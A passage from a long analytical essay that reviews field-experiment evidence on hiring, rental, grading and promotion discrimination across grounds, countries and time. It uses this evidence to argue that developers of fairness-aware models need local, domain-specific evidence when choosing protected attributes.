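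Some of this spread comes from lumping different groups together. Within race and national origin, the ratio is 0.54 for applicants with Arab, Maghrebi or Middle Eastern names, 0.64 for Black applicants and 0.82 for northern and western Europeans applying abroad. Within sexual orientation, it is 0.65 for applicants who mentioned a gay or lesbian organisation and 1.06 in the two experiments in which applicants simply disclosed their orientation. One study from Cyprus, with a ratio of 0.25, also considerably lowers the overall ratio for sexual orientation. Without the outliers, that ratio rises to 0.90 and the interval includes equal treatment.

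Lippens and colleagues conclude that employers penalise disability, older age and low attractiveness at least as severely as ethnicity. That was a useful corrective, since nearly half of the experiments concerned ethnicity. But the intervals for disability and attractiveness are wide, and later work has lowered several of the estimates. The journal version of 2023 put the penalty for older applicants at 34%, down from 42% in 2021. Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, then assembled 3,418 results from 283 studies and estimated the penalty for each group with and without a correction for publication bias. A selection:

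| Group | Results | Penalty, uncorrected | Penalty, corrected | 95% interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern and North African | 286 | 41% | 37% | 30% to 42% |
| Older | 233 | 38% | 27% | 22% to 32% |
| Muslim | 115 | 33% | 23% | 11% to 33% |
| Criminal record | 63 | 34% | 23% | 12% to 33% |
| Gay or lesbian affiliation | 179 | 44% | 22% | 2% to 37% |
| Physical disability | 48 | 33% | 21% | 13% to 27% |
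| Low attractiveness | 47 | 29% | 18% | 3% to 30% |
| Black | 407 | 25% | 17% | 10% to 23% |
| Mental disorder | 24 | 19% | 15% | 12% to 18% |

The correction halves the penalty for a gay or lesbian affiliation and reduces those for age, physical disability and attractiveness by about a third. It barely changes the penalty for Middle Eastern and North African applicants. The disability penalty is then close to that for Black applicants but well below that for Middle Eastern and North African applicants, so whether disability hurts an applicant's chances as much as ethnicity does depends on the ethnic group. The evidence for a comparable penalty is stronger for older age, and it counts against protecting ethnicity while leaving out age.

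### Disability is many grounds

The experiments themselves help explain the wide interval for disability. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviewed 69 studies published between 1972 and January 2025. Twenty-eight were original audits, in which researchers applied for jobs, and 36 were experiments whose participants knew they were taking part in research. The other five followed up earlier audits. The review did not pool the results, because an average would reduce them to a single comparison between disabled and non-disabled people.

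Wheelchair users are the group researchers have tested most. All 14 audits that included them found a significant gap, though one of these tested AI screening models instead of employers. In nine, the non-disabled applicant was at least 1.5 times as likely to hear back. In a British experiment with secretarial jobs, for example, 45% of applications from non-disabled candidates got a reply, compared with 29% of those from wheelchair users. The direction of the gap is as consistent as any finding in this literature, but its size varies more.

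For other conditions the results differ more. A Greek experiment found a gap of 44 percentage points for men with HIV. In Hong Kong, 36% of applicants without a disability got a reply, compared with 13% of those who had formerly been depressed. Two European audits of mental illness found gaps below ten points. Most studies that directly compared mental conditions with physical impairments found that applicants with mental conditions did worse. The corrected figures from Lippens show a larger penalty for physical disability, but many of the direct comparisons asked participants to rate hypothetical applicants.

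Among the non-audit experiments on visible impairments, ten found no difference, four found that participants preferred the disabled applicant, and five found a penalty. People who know they are being studied seem to treat wheelchair users more kindly than employers with a real vacancy do. A developer who relied on these ratings could wrongly conclude that wheelchair users need no protection.

Researchers have rarely tested how employers respond to real job applications that mention autism, multiple sclerosis or cancer. Only one of the 28 audits took place outside Europe and the United States, so there is no evidence to draw on for most combinations of condition and country. A single "disabled" variable would also merge people whom employers treat very differently.

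### Hiring compared with renting

A landlord who gets thirty emails about a flat also has to choose whom to answer, so researchers can run nearly the same experiment there. Devos and colleagues put the two kinds of experiment into one model, which they fitted separately for each of five grounds:

ln PRR = a + b × H + controls + differences between studies, groups, countries and years + error

H is 1 for hiring and 0 for renting, so b measures the difference between the two markets. e^b is the ratio in hiring divided by the ratio in renting, and a value below 1 means more discrimination in hiring. The model also lets b vary by country. The controls include the applicant's gender and whether the researchers counted only invitations as favourable replies. The intervals for the last three grounds are approximations from the published standard deviations.

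| Ground | Results | b | Hiring ratio as a multiple of renting ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | 1,670 | −0.15 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Social origin | 101 | +0.43 | 1.54 | 1.14 to 2.08 |
| Disability | 187 | −0.21 | 0.81 | 0.53 to 1.25 |
| Sex and gender | 716 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.61 |
| Sexual orientation | 254 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.55 to 1.78 |

Devos and colleagues read differences in logarithms as percentages. They report that the ethnic gap is about 15% larger in hiring than in renting (interval 6% to 25%), and that the gap by social origin, meaning class and wealth, is about 43% larger in renting (13% to 73%). This shortcut is nearly accurate for small differences, but not for the one by social origin. If poorer applicants had a ratio of 0.90 in hiring, the model would put their ratio in renting at about 0.58. A landlord who relied on evidence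 from hiring would treat class as a minor ground of discrimination, when it may be the main one. The estimate for social origin rests on few results, but it held up after correction for publication bias and became larger.

The difference between renting and hiring is more certain for ethnicity, and much smaller. A ratio of 0.80 in renting would correspond to about 0.69 in hiring. A developer who used one market's figure for the other would misjudge the size of the discrimination somewhat but still be right about whether ethnicity matters.

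The markets don't differ significantly on the other three grounds, but this doesn't show that they are alike. In the main model, the ratio for women in hiring could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the ratio in renting. The correction model is more informative on two of these grounds. It puts the difference between the markets at 3% for disability and 5% for sex, with intervals that stay within about 15% either way. It yields no usable estimate for sexual orientation.

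Individual countries may differ from the average even where the average difference is close to zero. For disability, the market difference has a standard deviation of 0.55 across countries on the log scale, five times the figure for ethnicity. In a country one standard deviation from the average, the multiple in the table would be larger or smaller by a factor of about 1.7. This estimate is rough because it is based on 187 results from 14 countries, but it suggests that the relation between hiring and renting may differ between countries.

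Other domains have far less evidence. Devos and colleagues cite one comparison of racial discrimination in the United States, which found more of it in housing and employment than in health care or education.

### Nine countries

*Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* (Quillian, Heath and colleagues, 2019) pooled 97 field experiments on race and ethnicity in hiring, with about 200,000 applications. Its discrimination ratio is the majority's reply rate divided by the minority's, so a higher number means more discrimination. The next table compares each country's ratio with the United States ratio, adjusting for the minority tested, the type of job, the applicants' education and several other differences between experiments. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

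| Country | Experiments | Discrimination ratio relative to the US | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 21 | 1.43 | 1.18 to 1.74 |
| Sweden | 7 | 1.30 | 0.98 to 1.76 |
| Canada | 7 | 1.11 | 0.89 to 1.37 |
| Great Britain | 10 | 1.11 | 0.84 to 1.45 |
| Belgium | 3 | 1.04 | 0.82 to 1.32 |
| Netherlands | 10 | 1.03 | 0.85 to 1.25 |
| Norway | 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.27 |
| United States | 30 | 1.00 | (reference) |
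| Germany | 5 | 0.92 | 0.72 to 1.19 |

In France and Sweden, white applicants got roughly 65% to 100% more replies than non-white ones, a positive response ratio between 0.50 and 0.61. In Germany, the United States and Norway they got 20% to 40% more, a ratio between 0.71 and 0.83. These differences are large, but only France clearly differs from the United States, and the order in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance. All five German experiments used Turkish applicants, and all four Norwegian ones used Pakistani applicants. Great Britain would move up beside France and Sweden if one counted only experiments since 1989, of which it has three.

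Outcome gaps would be a poor substitute for this ranking. Across countries, the discrimination ratio correlates at only about 0.2 with the gap in unemployment between immigrants and natives, and at 0.5 with employment gaps adjusted for education and age. A developer who used unemployment figures to identify the worst countries would often choose the wrong ones.

Within a country, Quillian and colleagues found similar levels of discrimination against Black, Middle Eastern and Asian applicants, and clearly less against white immigrants. A model in which the ranking of minorities varied by country fitted worse after they penalised it for complexity. This seems to contradict the large differences between ethnic groups in the worldwide figures, but those differences may partly reflect where researchers tested each group. Lippens and colleagues had 31 experiments on Arab and Middle Eastern applicants,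 28 of them in Europe, and 26 on Black applicants, 17 of them in the Americas. With outliers excluded, Black applicants fared worse in Europe (0.56) than in the Americas (0.68).

Age discrimination also differs between Europe, where the ratio for older applicants was 0.52, and the United States, where it was 0.69. However, the "older" applicants in the European experiments were generally younger (37 to 56, compared with 50 to 66). Lippens and colleagues point out that fewer people aged 55 to 64 have jobs in Belgium and France than in the United States. This is consistent with the lower European ratio, but the United Kingdom, which supplied several of the European experiments, had an employment rate almost equal to the American one.

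### Changes over time

A national study of hiring discrimination may stay relevant for years, because the average level of discrimination seems to change little. *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities in Six Western Countries* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) covered Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. According to Northwestern Now's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023), it used 90 studies with 174,000 applications, the oldest from 1969, and found no change on average. For the United States, this agrees with *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017), which found that since 1989 white applicants had received 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos.

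The six-country average does not show some changes over time. According to Lippens's summary, discrimination fell in France and rose in the Netherlands, and applicants of Middle Eastern and North African origin faced more of it in the 2000s than in the 1990s. France tops the ranking, which uses experiments up to 2016, but may therefore be less likely to rank first today.

Discrimination may also rise when the labour market is weak. Lippens compared the results of each experiment with the gap between unemployment at the time and a balanced rate, defined as the square root of the unemployment rate times the vacancy rate. With 8% unemployment and 2% vacancies, the balanced rate is √(0.08 × 0.02), or 4%, so unemployment is 4 points above it. In western Europe, the positive response ratio for ethnic minorities was about 7% lower for each point above the balanced rate. Four points would lower a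 ratio of 0.80 to about 0.60, a drop as large as the difference between most pairs of countries in the ranking.

An experiment run during a boom could therefore understate the discrimination minorities will face in a recession. However, while Lippens found a similar pattern for older workers, there was none for racial minorities in North America, and Quillian and colleagues found no link between discrimination and local unemployment.

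### Caste in India

Only 15 of the 3,418 results in the dataset that Lippens assembled come from India, which has well over a billion people. Caste, the most important ground of discrimination in India, is missing from the European list of grounds that machine learning researchers tend to copy.

The results of experiments in India differ. Thorat and Attewell (2007), in *The Legacy of Social Exclusion*, answered newspaper advertisements for private-sector jobs with matched applications under different surnames. Compared with a high-caste Hindu name, the odds of a favourable reply were about two thirds as high for a Dalit name (Dalits are the castes long treated as untouchable) and about one third as high for a Muslim name.

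Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues (2009), in *Labor market discrimination in Delhi*, sent 3,160 applications to 371 openings in software and call centres. They found no evidence of discrimination against lower castes in software jobs, but some lower-caste applicants to call centres got significantly fewer replies. Muslims faced no measurable penalty in either sector. Call centres hire for spoken English and manner, which a CV conveys badly, so recruiters may have used surnames to guess at these skills, but the experiment can't confirm this.

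This is a strong case for premise 2, because the result changes with the occupation even though the ground and the country stay the same. A software company and a call centre in Delhi would need different evidence. However, the sample is small, and not detecting a gap in software doesn't prove equal treatment.

### Employers within one country

Even a precise national figure for one occupation averages over employers who behave differently. In most experiments, each employer receives only one or two applications, too few to measure how employers differ. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, enough to estimate a gap for each company.

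Kline, Rose and Walters found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Industry explained about half of the variation in the gap across companies, while location within the United States explained little.

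The average was even less informative about gender. Men and women had similar contact rates overall, but Lippens and colleagues note that some companies favoured men and others favoured women. These opposite preferences cancel out in a national average, so a company can't tell from that average whether its own recruiters favour either gender.

This complicates the survey proposal, as well as any attempt to find a worldwide figure. If the company with 2,000 sales applications trains its model on its own past decisions, any discrimination in its labels comes from its own managers. National evidence gives an estimate of how likely those managers are to have discriminated, and evidence from the same industry gives a better one, but neither establishes that they did.

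### Why discrimination varies

A good theory of why discrimination varies would let a developer predict it where nobody has measured it. Devos and colleagues suggest that prejudice explains why the ethnic gap is larger in hiring than in rental housing. An employer will see a new employee every day, as will colleagues and customers, whereas a landlord may rarely meet a tenant, so dislike of a group should matter more in hiring.

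If so, the penalty should also be larger in jobs with more contact, but there is little evidence that it is. Quillian and colleagues found no significant difference for jobs that involve customers. In one of the disability experiments that Schwitter and colleagues review, applicants with a facial disfigurement did worse in such jobs, but wheelchair users did not. In France, the gap for deaf applicants was twice as large in care work as in administration, though hearing may affect how well someone can do care work.

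Statistical discrimination is the more natural explanation for social origin. A landlord loses money when a tenant can't pay, and signs of class are a clue to income. An employer already knows the applicant's qualifications, so class adds little information. But landlords could also treat ethnicity as a clue to income, and the ethnic gap is smaller in renting. The theory fits both patterns only if landlords infer less from ethnicity than from class, or if prejudice among employers outweighs the inference landlords make. The pooled results can't distinguish between these explanations.

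Experiments that vary the information in an application are a better test of whether employers discriminate out of prejudice or because they know too little about applicants. If they know too little, a fuller application should narrow the gap. In a British experiment that Schwitter and colleagues describe, researchers added a good reference and extra skills to some applications, and the gap for wheelchair users widened. This is evidence of prejudice, at least in this case. The link between discrimination and unemployment does little to separate the two explanations. Employers can act on prejudice more easily when applicants are plentiful, but Lippens points out that employers with outdated beliefs about a group could produce the same pattern.

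Law and institutions are the usual explanation for differences between countries. The wording of the law can't fully explain them, because the EU's 2000 directives set similar requirements for all member states, yet France and Germany are at opposite ends of the ranking. Enforcement and monitoring are more likely explanations. France collects little data on ethnicity, while large American employers must report the composition of their workforce to the government. In Northwestern Now's *Hiring discrimination the problem that won't go away* (2023), Quillian says enforcement and accountability are the keys to reducing discrimination. However, Norway and Germany have low rates of discrimination without the American system.

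The best argument that hiring practices in particular affect discrimination comes from Germany, where application files are unusually full and discrimination in hiring is low. Quillian and colleagues point out that discrimination in housing is not low there, so a general lack of prejudice among Germans is unlikely to explain the difference in hiring.

The international comparison can rule out simple theories more easily than it can confirm one. A colonial past doesn't predict the ranking, since Sweden is near the top, and neither does a history of slavery, since the United States is near the bottom. The local share of immigrants doesn't predict discrimination either. Researchers can randomise the name on a CV, but not a country's laws or a landlord's exposure to unpaid rent. With only nine countries and dozens of differences between them, several explanations will always fit. A developer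 therefore shouldn't use any of these theories to estimate discrimination where it hasn't been measured.

### Where the variation is small

For ethnicity in hiring, premise 2 is weaker than the ranking suggests. Quillian and colleagues estimated discrimination for 26 combinations of country and minority, and 25 of the estimates pointed to discrimination against the minority. The exception, for white immigrants in the Netherlands, was based on very little data. Even with no local experiments, a developer in a Western country would rarely be wrong to assume that non-white applicants face discrimination.

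The model by Devos and colleagues gives a rough standard deviation between countries of 0.14 on the log scale for ethnic discrimination in hiring, if general country differences and those specific to hiring are independent. The nine countries in the ranking have almost exactly the same spread. With an average ratio of 0.70, about two thirds of countries would then have ratios between 0.61 and 0.80. Studies within the same country vary nearly as much, with a standard deviation of 0.12. One small local experiment may therefore be a worse guide to discrimination in a country than the international average, and the best estimate would combine the two.

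Older applicants also face a substantial hiring penalty on both continents with data. Local evidence is most useful where the direction or rough size of discrimination is uncertain, as it is for class (where it depends on the market), particular disabilities, and sex. Across the 62 experiments that compared women with men, the average ratio was 1.05, but the prediction interval ran from 0.65 to 1.69. A developer couldn't tell from the average alone which sex local employers disadvantage.

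## Gender gaps in education and in leadership

The sex at a disadvantage varies even more outside hiring. Girls now do better than boys in much of schooling, while men hold most senior jobs almost everywhere. But most figures on schooling and leadership measure gaps in outcomes, and only a few studies test whether teachers or managers treat one sex unfairly.

### Who finishes school

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published a report on gender on 8 October 2026. *联合国教科文组织报告：全球教育性别差距缩小* (Luo, 2026) summarises it for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Worldwide, girls and boys now enrol in equal numbers at every stage from pre-school to upper secondary. But in some places far fewer girls than boys finish, and in others girls are ahead. UN Women's *SDG 4*, on the UN's goal for education, gives more examples.

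| Children | Stage completed | Girls compared with boys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest households, Angola | Upper secondary | 30 girls for every 100 boys | Luo |
| Poorest households, Mozambique | Upper secondary | At most 30 girls for every 100 boys | UN Women |
| Rural India | Upper secondary | 59 girls for every 100 boys | Luo |
| Rural Senegal | Upper secondary | Fewer than 60 girls for every 100 boys | UN Women |
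| Cambodia | Primary | Girls' completion rate 11 points higher | Luo |

The Cambodian figure is for primary school, so girls there might still be behind at the end of secondary school. It is also recent. In 1981, girls were 22 points behind, so a developer who relied on old evidence would protect the wrong sex.

National totals can hide gaps as large as the Angolan one. UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) describes data on gender as relatively strong, unlike data on wealth, location, disability and ethnicity. A developer may therefore know how girls compare with boys in a country but be unable to find data on poor girls in its villages.

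Much of the girls' disadvantage comes from outside the school. According to Luo, UNESCO considers early marriage and pregnancy the main obstacles. The share of girls who marry before 18 fell from 25% in 2000 to 18% in 2025, but it is still 31% in sub-Saharan Africa. About 6 million pregnant girls and young mothers there were out of school in 2024, and fewer than 5% of girls who become pregnant or have a child return to school. Transport costs, poor sanitation and unsafe journeys keep other girls out of school.

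Some of the disadvantage comes from direct discrimination by governments. Several countries have repealed bans on pregnant girls and young mothers attending school, but only 35% of countries have laws that explicitly protect these girls' right to education.

### Test scores at age 15

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, measures what pupils know instead of whether they finish. In the 2025 round, according to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, girls scored 30 points higher than boys in reading on average across OECD countries. Boys scored 13 points higher in mathematics. Pupils of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year, so the reading gap is worth roughly a year and a half of schooling and the mathematics gap about eight months. (The OECD advises caution with this conversion.)

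Girls and boys had almost equal average scores in science, but boys' scores were more spread out. Among the weakest pupils, girls scored 12 points higher, and among the strongest, boys scored 10 points higher. A model that picks pupils for remedial science could therefore select more boys than girls, and so could a model that picks pupils for an advanced class.

The direction of the gap also depends on the country, mainly in mathematics and science. *PISA scores show Filipino boys are being left behind* (2023) reports that in the 2022 round, girls led in reading in all but two of the 81 countries, while boys led in mathematics in only about half. In the Philippines, girls were 14 points ahead in mathematics as well. In the 2025 round, Israeli girls led by 38 points in reading and 14 in science, with no significant difference in mathematics, according to Ynetnews. In Ireland, boys were 7 points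 ahead in science, according to the Irish Examiner's *Maths and reading performance among Irish students drops sharply in recent years*.

Gender gaps can change quickly. Israeli boys' reading scores fell by about 46 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 17 points among boys across the OECD.

PISA tests only pupils who are still at school. Where many poor girls have left by 15, the average score of the girls who take the test may be higher than it would be if all girls that age took it. Girls can therefore score higher than boys in reading in a country where boys are more likely to complete school. A developer building a model to predict dropout needs the gap in completion rates.

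### The Global Gender Gap Index and its cap

A developer who wants one number per country will probably come across the Global Gender Gap Index, which the World Economic Forum has published since 2006. Its *Global Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) compares countries on economic participation and opportunity, educational attainment, health and survival, and political empowerment. Calculating the index takes four steps, and the Forum's *The Global Gender Gap Index methodology and technical notes* illustrates the first two.

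1. The Forum divides women's figure by men's for each indicator. If women hold 20% of ministerial posts, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25.
2. It cuts off any ratio above the "equality benchmark", which is 1 for everything except the two health indicators.
3. Within each dimension, it takes a weighted average of the ratios, giving more weight to indicators that vary less between countries. In education, the weights are about 46% for primary enrolment, 23% for secondary enrolment, 19% for literacy and 12% for university and other tertiary enrolment.
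4. It averages the four dimensions equally.

The cap in the second step can hide any disadvantage of boys and men. Suppose women in one country enrol at university at 1.3 times the rate of men, men in another country enrol at 1.3 times the rate of women, and education is otherwise equal in both. The cap lowers the first country's ratio from 1.3 to 1, so its education score is 100%. The second country's ratio is 0.77, so it loses 0.23 × 12% and scores about 97%, even though its gap is the same size.

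In its 2025 Global Gender Gap Report, the World Economic Forum gave Northern America a full parity score in education, although women's tertiary enrolment rate was around 30 percentage points above men's. For healthy life expectancy, the Forum sets the benchmark at a female-to-male ratio of 1.06 because women tend to live longer, and it treats a female advantage of five years as parity.

The cap suits the World Economic Forum's stated aim of ranking countries by how close they are to equality, not by whether women are ahead of men. Without it, a surplus of women at university could also offset a shortage of women in secondary schools. But a developer who reads 100% as "no gender gap" could miss a large group of boys who need help.

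The overall score is even less useful for choosing a protected attribute in education. *20 years on and gender gap parity is fracturing* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 145 economies in the 2026 edition have closed 69.2% of their gender gap, with scores of 61.7% for economic participation and 22.1% for political empowerment. Since all four dimensions count equally, education and health must average about 97%, and almost all of the remaining 31% gap comes from politics and the economy. Someone who used the overall score to justify protecting girls in a school system would be relying mostly on figures about politicians, managers and pay.

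Country rankings also don't show whether more boys or girls leave school early. Iceland ranks first with 93%, and Namibia fourth with 84.5%, ahead of the United Kingdom and Germany. To find out who leaves early, the developer should use the raw, uncapped ratio for the relevant stage of schooling and look at rural and poor pupils separately if the data allow it.

### Who leads

Women's share of jobs falls as seniority rises. The World Economic Forum's *Closing the Gender Gap in Senior Leadership* (2026) draws on LinkedIn profiles and on board data from Egon Zehnder, an executive recruitment firm. Allwork.Space's *Women Hold Just 19% Of CEO Roles As Global Gender Gap Persists* (2026) adds LinkedIn's figure for entry-level workers. *More women leaders emerge but 'critical imbalance' persists* (Tilo, 2026) reports figures for enterprises from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN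 agency for work. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* cites the Inter-Parliamentary Union on parliaments.

| Position | Women's share | Where and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level workers | 46% | LinkedIn, worldwide | Allwork.Space |
| All workers | 41.7% | LinkedIn, 70 economies, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
| Top-level management | 29.6% | LinkedIn, 70 economies, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
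| Executives (the "C-suite") | 24.6% | LinkedIn, 39 economies, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
| Chief executives | 19.1% | LinkedIn, 39 economies, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
| Chief executives | 28.2% | ILO, enterprises worldwide, 2025 | Tilo |
| Board chairs | 5.2% | Largest listed companies, 44 economies, 2024 | World Economic Forum |
| Board chairs | 30.9% | ILO, enterprises worldwide, 2025 | Tilo |
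| Members of parliament | 27.5% | Worldwide, 1 January 2026 | GZERO Media |

The two figures for board chairs differ by a factor of six because one covers only the largest listed companies. A developer should compare a client with similar companies, since a small family firm or a multinational could look good or bad when compared with the wrong group.

If women are 41.7% of workers and 29.6% of top managers, a working woman is about 59% as likely as a working man to be a top manager. The gap is similar among workers with a tertiary education. According to the World Economic Forum's *Labour markets, political leadership and supporting frameworks*, women make up 40.3% of these workers and 29.5% of top leaders with a tertiary education, which makes a woman in this group about 62% as likely as a man to be a top leader. Women now graduate at higher rates than men, so a lack of education is a poor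 explanation for the gap in leadership.

Women's share of top management ranges from 15.0% in Southern Asia to 34.6% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Part of that difference probably reflects how many women have jobs. Women are about 38% of chief executives in consumer services and 11% in construction. Their share of parliamentary seats varies more widely. Women hold 35.6% of seats in the Americas, and UN Women puts their share in Rwanda at 64%.

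Men outnumber women in leadership in every region and industry that the Forum covers, whereas the direction of the gap in education varies. The exceptions in leadership are in particular functions, such as human resources, where women hold 64.4% of chief officer posts. Women hold only 8.6% of chief technology officer posts. World Education Blog's *New 2025 Gender Report calls for more women at the top* (2025) reports that women led 81% of preschools and care centres in selected OECD countries, but also describes a glass ceiling in education leadership generally.

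The level at which women's share falls most also varies by industry. In construction, their share drops by about a third between jobs without management duties and middle management, and by only another 10% after that. In finance and technology, the first drop is about 15% and the second almost 25%. The relevant gap would therefore differ between a model that proposes candidates for middle management and one that proposes candidates for vice president, even in the same company.

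### Blind and non-blind grading

To find out whether teachers treat boys and girls differently, researchers compare grades from teachers who know the pupil with grades from examiners who don't. Suppose girls average 70 and boys 68 on an anonymous exam, while their own teachers give girls 75 and boys 70 on a similar one. The girls' lead grows from 2 points to 5, and the estimate of bias is the difference:

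bias = (75 − 70) − (70 − 68) = 3 points in favour of girls

This removes any difference in knowledge that affects both exams equally, but not other differences. If boys start revising only for the final anonymous exam, or if teachers also count behaviour in class, the result can look like bias in the marking.

*Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?* (Lavy, 2008) compares Israeli pupils' results on two similar school-leaving exams, one marked by their own school and one marked anonymously by outside examiners for the state. The schools' marking was biased against boys in every subject tested, including mathematics and physics, by roughly 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, although Lavy had expected bias against girls. The size of the bias depended heavily on the teacher's characteristics, which suggests that teachers caused it, rather than differences in how boys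 and girls prepared.

*Boys lag behind* (Terrier, 2020) found that middle school teachers in France favoured girls when marking mathematics. Boys whose teachers were more biased made less progress over the next three years, and Terrier attributes 21% of boys' falling behind girls in mathematics to biased grading. The same bias made girls more likely to choose a science track later. These findings connect treatment with outcomes, which PISA can't do.

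Teachers do not always favour girls. *On the origins of gender gaps in human capital* (Lavy and Sand, 2018) followed three cohorts of Israeli pupils from sixth grade. In mathematics, girls did better when the marking was anonymous and boys did better when teachers knew the names. *Professors in core science fields are not always biased against women* (Breda and Ly, 2015) compared anonymous written exams with oral exams for entry to the École Normale Supérieure, an elite French college. Examiners favoured women in male-dominated subjects such as mathematics and men in female-dominated ones such as literature. The direction of bias can therefore change with the pupils' age and the subject within a single country.

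*Discrimination in Grading* (2012) uses a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem of comparing two different exams. Hanna and Linden randomly assigned a gender, age and caste to the cover sheet of each exam paper, then asked Indian teachers to mark the papers. Teachers gave papers with a lower-caste cover scores 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, but the researchers found no discrimination by gender. This is consistent with the large completion gap in rural India, because families can take girls out of school even when teachers mark them fairly.

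### Hiring by type of job

In hiring, correspondence experiments can isolate how employers treat applicants. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2023), in *On the trajectory of discrimination*, pooled 244 results from 85 field experiments with 361,645 applications, conducted between 1976 and 2020. They registered their analysis plan in advance and recruited a "red team" of independent experts to criticise their methods.

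The analysis separates jobs that people associate with men (male-typed), jobs they associate with women (female-typed), and mixed jobs. Employers used to prefer men for male-typed and mixed jobs. That preference shrank over the decades, and from 2009 onwards it was absent or slightly reversed. Discrimination against men who applied for female-typed jobs stayed about the same throughout.

Schaerer and colleagues also asked 312 scientists and 499 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups correctly expected discrimination against women to fall, but they overestimated how much remained. They also failed to predict that discrimination against men in female-typed jobs would persist. Developers' intuitions are likely to be wrong in the same way, which is a good reason to consult evidence before choosing a protected attribute.

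If both men and women commonly work in sales locally, the pooled evidence gives the company ranking 2,000 sales applicants little reason to expect a penalty against women at the first stage. But these experiments measure first replies to outside applicants, mostly for junior posts. A company could invite women to interview fairly and still promote them less often than men.

### Ratings of potential and promotion

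The best evidence on promotion comes from *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022), which uses a large North American retail chain's records on nearly 30,000 management-track employees from 2009 to 2015. Women were 56% of the chain's entry-level workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers.

Each year, managers rated their staff on performance in their current job and on potential to do well in a bigger one. On average, women got higher performance ratings than men but 8.3% lower potential ratings. Women were also 14% less likely to be promoted. Benson and colleagues estimate that the difference in potential ratings accounts for 30 to 50% of the promotion gap.

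Women later performed better than men who had received the same potential rating, which suggests that managers had underrated them and that women's lower ratings were unfair. The same was true of employees on the margin of promotion, so this test avoids the usual weakness of comparing averages across everyone selected. Even when women outperformed their rating, their next one was still low, so managers don't seem to have corrected the mistake with experience.

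This is much closer to evidence of discrimination than any count of chief executives, but it has limits. The study covers a single retailer. For people who weren't promoted, it measures later performance in their old job, while a rating of potential is supposed to predict performance in a more senior one. At least half of the promotion gap also has sources other than these ratings. The World Economic Forum likewise says that women with strong performance reviews may still seem less ready for promotion, and blames vague criteria that leave room for stereotypes.

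### Other explanations for the leadership gap

Subject choice, working hours and parenthood can create a gap even if no manager rates women unfairly. In *Dynamics of the Gender Gap for Young Professionals in the Financial and Corporate Sectors*, Bertrand, Goldin and Katz (2010) followed University of Chicago business school graduates. Men and women started on nearly identical earnings, but a decade later men earned far more. Three differences explained about 84% of the gap over the whole period: training before graduation (such as the number of finance courses taken and grades), career interruptions, and weekly hours. The study is about pay, but the same differences would probably affect promotion.

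LinkedIn's data fit this account. According to the Forum, women are 55% more likely than men to take a career break, and their breaks last 19.6 months on average, compared with 13.9 for men. Among executives, women are 11 times as likely as men to have stopped work for full-time parenting. A break therefore doesn't rule out a senior job, but the executive data don't measure how many other women missed one because of a break.

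Even if working hours or career breaks explain the gender gap in leadership, the employer may still be discriminating, since a rule that reserves director posts for people with unbroken careers could be indirect discrimination.

The "pipeline" explanation is that today's leaders started work decades ago, when fewer women were entering such careers, and that the gap will close as older men retire. Hakspiel and Guo (2026), in *Gender parity in senior leadership*, reject the idea that too few women are willing to lead and blame barriers in how companies recognise and promote talent. The Forum's report cites the fairly equal numbers of men and women at entry level as evidence. That argument is weak by itself, because people now at entry level won't be candidates for chief executive for another twenty or thirty years.

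The trend is better evidence that the pipeline is not the full explanation. Women's share of top management rose by 2.8 percentage points between 2015 and 2025. At that pace, it would take about 43 years, roughly a whole career, to reach their present share of the workforce. Their share of new executive hires rose from 20.2% in 2015 to 26.6% in 2022 and has stayed at about 27% since. The Forum also reports that women in the jobs that usually lead to chief executive are less likely than men in those jobs to become chief executive. But the women and men in those jobs might also differ, for instance in the size of the division they run.

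Informal contacts may explain some of the remaining gap. Among people below executive level, men have 52% more LinkedIn connections to executives than women do. In the United States, 45% of men and 31% of women say they have a sponsor, a senior colleague who promotes their career. These differences could disadvantage women even if no manager gave a biased rating, and a model that used recommendations from senior staff as an input could reflect that disadvantage.

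### A dropout model and a promotion model

Suppose a ministry of education wants to predict which pupils will leave school early, so that it can offer them tutoring and money. Being selected is good for the pupil. The country has 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls. Without help, 250 of the boys and 140 of the girls would leave early. These rates are invented, but the 11-point gap between them is like the one in Cambodian primary schools. The ministry has 390 places, just enough for every pupil who would leave.

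If someone tells the ministry to protect women and it reserves half the places for girls, 195 go to each sex. All 140 girls at risk get help, along with 55 girls who would have finished anyway, while 55 boys who will leave get none. "Protect women" is the wrong instruction here, even if the country has few women in parliament and a low score on the Global Gender Gap Index.

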